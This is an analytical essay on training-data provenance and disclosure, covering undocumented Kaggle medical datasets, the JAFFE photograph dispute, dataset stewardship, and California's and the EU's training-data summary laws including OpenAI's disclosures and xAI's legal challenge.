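More recent cases involve data whose origin was never documented. In 2026, Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reported that the statisticians Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett had found 124 papers that built medical prediction models from two datasets on Kaggle, a site where anyone can upload data. Nobody could establish where the patient records came from. They contained thousands of duplicates and suspiciously few missing values, so they may not describe real patients.

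The blanks should have led users to reject the data, at least for medical work. Some users filled them in instead, and different papers traced the same stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, to volunteers and to a consulting firm's health records. Most of the papers recommended using their models on patients. Many users apparently treat a dataset's popularity as a substitute for documentation. When Gibson and Barnett challenged one paper, an author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same dataset.

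Journals have begun to act, but only after publication. Springer Nature retracted three of the papers because their authors couldn't show where the data came from. Retraction Watch also reports that the publisher had earlier acted on nearly 40 publications whose models were trained on children's faces without consent or verification. Kaggle said it relies on its community to report where data comes from, and that the two patient datasets didn't break its rules.

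### The JAFFE photographs

Users can also break clear terms, according to the psychologist and image researcher Michael Lyons. In 1996 he and two colleagues in Japan made JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten women posing facial expressions. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, writes that the women consented on the basis of the dataset's terms of use. These terms allowed non-commercial scientific research and limited reproduction in scholarly articles, but prohibited redistribution.

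In September 2019, the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition in Milan about the images used to train AI. Apollo's review, *Trevor Paglen trains his sights on the rise of machine vision*, confirms that JAFFE was among the 17 datasets on show. By Lyons's account, the exhibition included more than a hundred JAFFE photographs, and others appeared at a Paris fashion event in January 2020. Neither he nor the women had given permission. Visitors and press photographers spread the images online, and Getty Images offered one for sale in which a volunteer was recognisable. She had since become a university dean, according to *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (Lyons, 2021). Lyons got Getty to remove the picture but could not reverse the spread of the other images.

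Lyons is the source for most of what is available from the other side. He reports that the gallery, the Fondazione Prada, defended the exhibition as non-commercial scientific research, and he quotes Crawford as saying that visitors who recognised a face could have it removed. In September 2021, Paglen accused Lyons on Twitter of harassment and of trying to stop him from showing work. None of these replies explains why the women had no say beforehand. The omission is harder to excuse because Crawford and Paglen themselves object to the classification of people's images "without their consent or participation" in *Excavating AI*, the essay that accompanied the exhibition.

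The essay later appeared in the journal *AI & Society*. In November 2021, *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) announced that the editor had removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns". This supports Lyons's complaint about the article, though the notice doesn't mention the exhibitions.

The editor also removed a sentence in which Crawford and Paglen had written that JAFFE was intended to help machines recognise emotions. The claim is still in the online essay. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, replies that his team made JAFFE to test a theory of how people perceive expressions, as stated in its documentation. But he also recounts working with a colleague to train a neural network on the photographs, and how JAFFE became a common benchmark. Crawford and Paglen therefore had good reason to discuss it as a training set, but not to say that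 its creators had intended it as one.

There is a case for exhibiting such images, since the public can't easily judge datasets it never sees. But Crawford and Paglen could have obscured the faces or asked the women for permission. Lyons contacted at least one of them in 2020, so a request through him would probably have reached some of the others.

### Keeping control after release

Lyons now vets requests for JAFFE instead of relying on users' honesty. Vetting would deter some misuse, but he reports that the Milan exhibition also showed faces from two datasets whose owners require a signed application. A signed agreement can't prevent a breach, though it gives the owner someone to hold responsible.

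Gated access also makes open research harder. Applications take time, and people outside universities may not qualify. More seriously, a creator who controls access can turn away critics. The team that found résumés and passports in CommonPool did not need permission to examine the data. An independent panel could decide on applications instead of the creator, if someone paid for it.

Agreements would work better if they explicitly covered models and derived datasets, as Peng and colleagues recommend. Few dataset creators have the legal training to write such terms. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* suggests that the resource, a proposed American facility for academic researchers, could publish standard licences for dataset creators to use. It also suggests extra scrutiny before anyone releases a derived dataset or a trained model.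 This would slow reuse but catch problems the original creators couldn't foresee.

Persistent identifiers are much easier to use and place almost no burden on open research. A Digital Object Identifier (DOI) is a permanent reference for a paper or dataset, and it can lead to a page that stays up after the files are removed. Such a page could have preserved the licences of both withdrawn datasets, which disappeared along with their official websites. If authors cited the DOI, anyone could also find the papers that used the dataset. This depends on authors citing the original dataset as well as the derived version they downloaded.

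The same page could carry a withdrawal notice that gives the reason and states whether people should stop using existing copies. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) calls change notification "a missing piece of our data infrastructure". Registered users could get the notice by email, but nobody can email the people who made CommonPool's 2 million downloads. Journals and conferences could reach many of them by requiring authors to check for withdrawn datasets before publication, much as some have proposed for citations of retracted papers.

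Withdrawing a dataset can also destroy evidence. If a company trained a product on a dataset that is no longer available, outsiders can't examine the data to explain the product's mistakes. Peng and colleagues quote Crawford and Paglen on this problem. One compromise is to end general access but keep a copy for approved auditors. The data would then not be completely deleted, so anyone who had withdrawn consent would have good reason to object.

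All of this needs someone to answer requests, review derived datasets and update the documentation for as long as people use the data, which Peng and colleagues call stewardship. Labeled Faces in the Wild got its disclaimer 12 years after its release, and the students who build a dataset have usually moved on by then. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* raises the option of giving the work to independent organisations, but with doubts about whether they would find funding or whether universities would give such work much recognition. With so little money available, it makes sense to give every dataset a permanent page and a way to announce withdrawal, and to reserve expensive vetting and review for datasets in which people can be recognised.

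## Training-data disclosure required by law

Dataset creators mostly decide for themselves how much to document, but California and the European Union now require companies that train generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement applies to the model's developer, even if the datasheet for a dataset it used is blank.

### Two public summaries compared with a datasheet

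California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The main provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve categories. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, note that companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model must also comply. Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or by federal defence bodies are exempt.

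Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Providers of older models have until August 2027.

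| | Datasheet | AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | How the creators got the data, and whether from the people themselves or a third party | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, crawlers and the main websites crawled; general descriptions of the rest |
| Personal data | Whether anyone is identifiable, and what sensitive data is present | Whether there is any | No field, except for data from the provider's own users |
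| Notice | Whether people were told, and the wording | None | None |
| Consent | Whether people agreed, the wording, and how to withdraw | None | None |
| Licence | Licence, terms of use and third-party restrictions | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of it | Whether rightsholders licensed private data, and how the provider respects opt-outs |
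| Collection dates | When the creators collected the data, and whether it is older than that | Collection period, and date of first use | Latest date of collection, and period of crawling |

Neither law requires companies to state whether people knew about the collection or agreed to it. AB 2013 does require developers to disclose whether their data includes personal information, but it uses the definition in California's privacy law, which exempts much publicly available material. A developer that had scraped thousands of public profiles might therefore have grounds for answering "no", even though someone documenting the same profiles in a datasheet would have to state that people could be identified.

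A datasheet also describes one dataset, whereas a company may have trained on hundreds. An earlier draft of AB 2013 required a "description of each dataset", but legislators replaced this with the high-level summary. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says that providing one summary for all datasets is arguably contrary to the law's purpose, since a bare list of sources doesn't show who supplied which dataset.

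### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act demands more for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires their providers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to check it for bias and gaps. Annex IV lists the technical documentation they must keep and mentions "datasheets", which should describe where the training data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled or cleaned. The Act doesn't define "datasheet" or adopt Gebru and colleagues' questions, and the documentation is for authorities and assessors, not the public.

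Article 10 doesn't mention consent either, but for personal data it covers the original purpose of collection. The company building a fracture detector from the merged X-rays would therefore have to find out that the hospital had limited the use of its X-rays to lung research.

These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The later date would probably apply to the fracture detector.

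### OpenAI's answers in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Set against the twelve categories, it contains the following:

| Category | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers, with no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
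| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" (a token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word) |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material |
| Copyright, trademarks, patents | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain; nothing on trademarks or patents |
| Bought or licensed | No direct answer, beyond the mention of partners |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it |
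| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance, and steps to reduce personal information |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's answer on personal information is evasive. The law requires developers to state whether their datasets include any, but OpenAI says only that they "may". It almost certainly knows that they do, since it takes steps to reduce the amount.

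The date of first use is puzzling, because OpenAI had trained well-known language models before 2021. OpenAI doesn't explain the date, but it may have counted only the systems that the law covers.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that many developers seem to have waited for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish first and will probably follow their example. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has a clearer layout, with numbered headings that make a missing answer easier to spot. But its answer on sources and owners is just as general: "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", some of them commissioned or synthetic.

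### What a data subject could learn

A woman who writes a public blog about her illness and also uses ChatGPT could learn from the California summary that OpenAI may have trained on personal information and that it uses some content from its users. She could not find out whether her blog was in the training data. She could opt out of training on her chats. She could also ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, though that is different from removing it from the training data.

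The European summary would give her a little more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl as a source of text, and she could search Common Crawl's public index for her blog's address. A match would prove that Common Crawl had archived the page, but not that OpenAI had kept it after filtering. OpenAI also names its own crawler, GPTBot, so she could block future visits if she controls the site's robots.txt file.

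The rest of OpenAI's disclosure is less helpful. Under the template's instructions, large providers should list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. But under "most relevant domain names crawled", OpenAI gives only kinds of site, such as research repositories and "community and general-interest sites". For data from private third parties, it mentions "a diverse set of domains and contexts" without naming a supplier. The woman couldn't tell from this whether a hospital or a data broker had passed on her records.

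She might also misread the answers on user data. OpenAI ticked "No" for training on interactions with the model itself, which hadn't been released, but "Yes" in the next answer, for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT.

The summary also came too late for her to object before training. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market, and had collected some of the data as late as 6 August.

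Privacy laws give people a right to see their own data, so in principle a person could ask a company directly for any of it used in training. Researchers at two Californian universities tried this with several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, from the NYU Engelberg Center, reports that the replies gave little information and that none addressed the request for training data. The researchers' colleagues have asked California's privacy agency to confirm that the right covers training data.

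### Scoring the first European summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues devised a way to grade the EU summaries. They split the template into 242 checks, such as one for the provider's name and one for its contact details. Each check concerns one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, which is weighted by the check's importance, and a second person verifies the result. Checks that don't apply to a model are left out, and the totals are converted to percentages and grades.

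In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from six leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found none. They did find four from smaller providers, along with a Microsoft file that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
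| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's file had no section on user data. In response to the template's yes-or-no question about scraping, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". SpeakLeash lost marks partly for sending readers to other documents for details of its public datasets.

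The exact percentages may not be reliable. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but their published figures don't match that average. A plain average would give SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 84%, reversing their published order. Apertus ranks first and Phi-4 last under either set of figures.

A good grade also gives no information about consent, because the checks follow the template, which has no field for it. Evaluators cannot compare most answers with the training data. The scores do show that small teams can complete the template properly, which makes it harder for a large company to claim that the task is too difficult.

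Large companies have since begun to publish summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The later summary for GPT-6 Astra has an entry in nearly every field, so it would probably score far above Microsoft's file for completeness. It would score lower for clarity than for completeness, because OpenAI's assurance that it accessed private data "in compliance with applicable laws" is no more informative than Microsoft's.

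### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block AB 2013. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". It argues that forcing it to reveal them would amount to taking its property, that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak about how it builds its models.

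The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out both sides' arguments on appeal. xAI fears that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The state regards the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from.

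The two sides also disagree about how important the public's interest in disclosure is. xAI dismisses it as "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California calls transparency "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The state's point about bias is weaker than it sounds because the law doesn't require developers to report on bias or on what they did about it, as the research group LawAI notes.

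On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the government may regulate more freely than other speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win.

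The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. A ruling for xAI would give the company only temporary relief, because neither court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

LawAI warns that xAI's reasoning, if accepted, would cast doubt on California's and New York's laws on AI safety disclosures, and perhaps on financial and environmental reporting requirements. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organisation's brief, which supports a relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

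xAI's argument about trade secrets is hard to accept on the evidence so far. OpenAI published its California summary without naming a single source, and xAI posted one in similarly broad terms. The complaint about vagueness is more persuasive, because "the sources or owners of the datasets" could mean a few categories or a list of names. California's defence may also come at a price. Having told the court that general descriptions are enough, the state would find it awkward to demand names later, and names are what data subjects need most.

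### Contents without reasons

Will Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents wouldn't explain why someone included them or how anyone could contest the choice. For instance, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. A company could list every page it collected without revealing that its crawler's settings favoured such sites.

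Orr also objects that documentation usually turns a messy process into a tidy story afterwards, so readers don't see that the creators could have decided differently. This applies to datasheets too, since they contain only the reasons their authors chose to write down.

His criticism of current summaries is fair, but it doesn't show that what a dataset contains matters less than why it was collected. The woman with the blog can't ask why a company collected it until she has some evidence that the company did. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator, who might get a dataset's name and a range of dates to check. A lawyer can use those details to decide which records to request, though they don't prove copying.

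Summaries also let investigators compare a company's statements. In California, OpenAI wrote that it started collecting data in about 2018. In its European summary for GPT-6 Astra, it gave the period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026, a period that begins before the company existed. Older pages from someone else's archive might explain the difference. Because OpenAI published both statements, anyone can now ask it about the difference.

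Getting an answer usually takes legal power. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, from a span of 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found such a low number "rather fanciful". Meta made that disclosure in the lawsuit, not under AB 2013, and the claimants challenged it before a judge, which someone reading a summary on a website cannot do.

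AB 2013 sets no penalty for a poor summary. Popular AI expects California to rely on its Unfair Competition Law and notes that the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund for monitoring and enforcement.

### What the Irish regulator found

Regulators can demand much more than a public summary. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, in which companies voluntarily discussed products before launch. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the supervision covered about 180 products and services and thousands of pages of risk assessments, briefings and other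 documents.

Transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to Woollacott. The figure includes every kind of failure to inform people, so it doesn't measure how well companies document training data. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as to avoid helping criminals evade fraud-detection software. The commission also criticised notices that were hard to find, not addressed to users, or about features that people didn't use.

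The Data Protection Commission says in its *DPC AI Insights Report* that it secured significant improvements and that most of its discussions ended in recommendations. The regulator is judging its own work, and companies that volunteer for supervision may be more cooperative than others. But its method has an advantage over both public summaries, because officials can read confidential documents, question the company and ask for changes before it releases a product.

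The commission also insists that telling people afterwards doesn't excuse a company from telling them before it uses their data. AB 2013 requires a summary only before a system's release, and the EU template is for models about to go on the market, so training is already over by then. A company could therefore publish a flawless summary and still have broken the GDPR's rules on notice, and people might first learn from that summary that their data was used.
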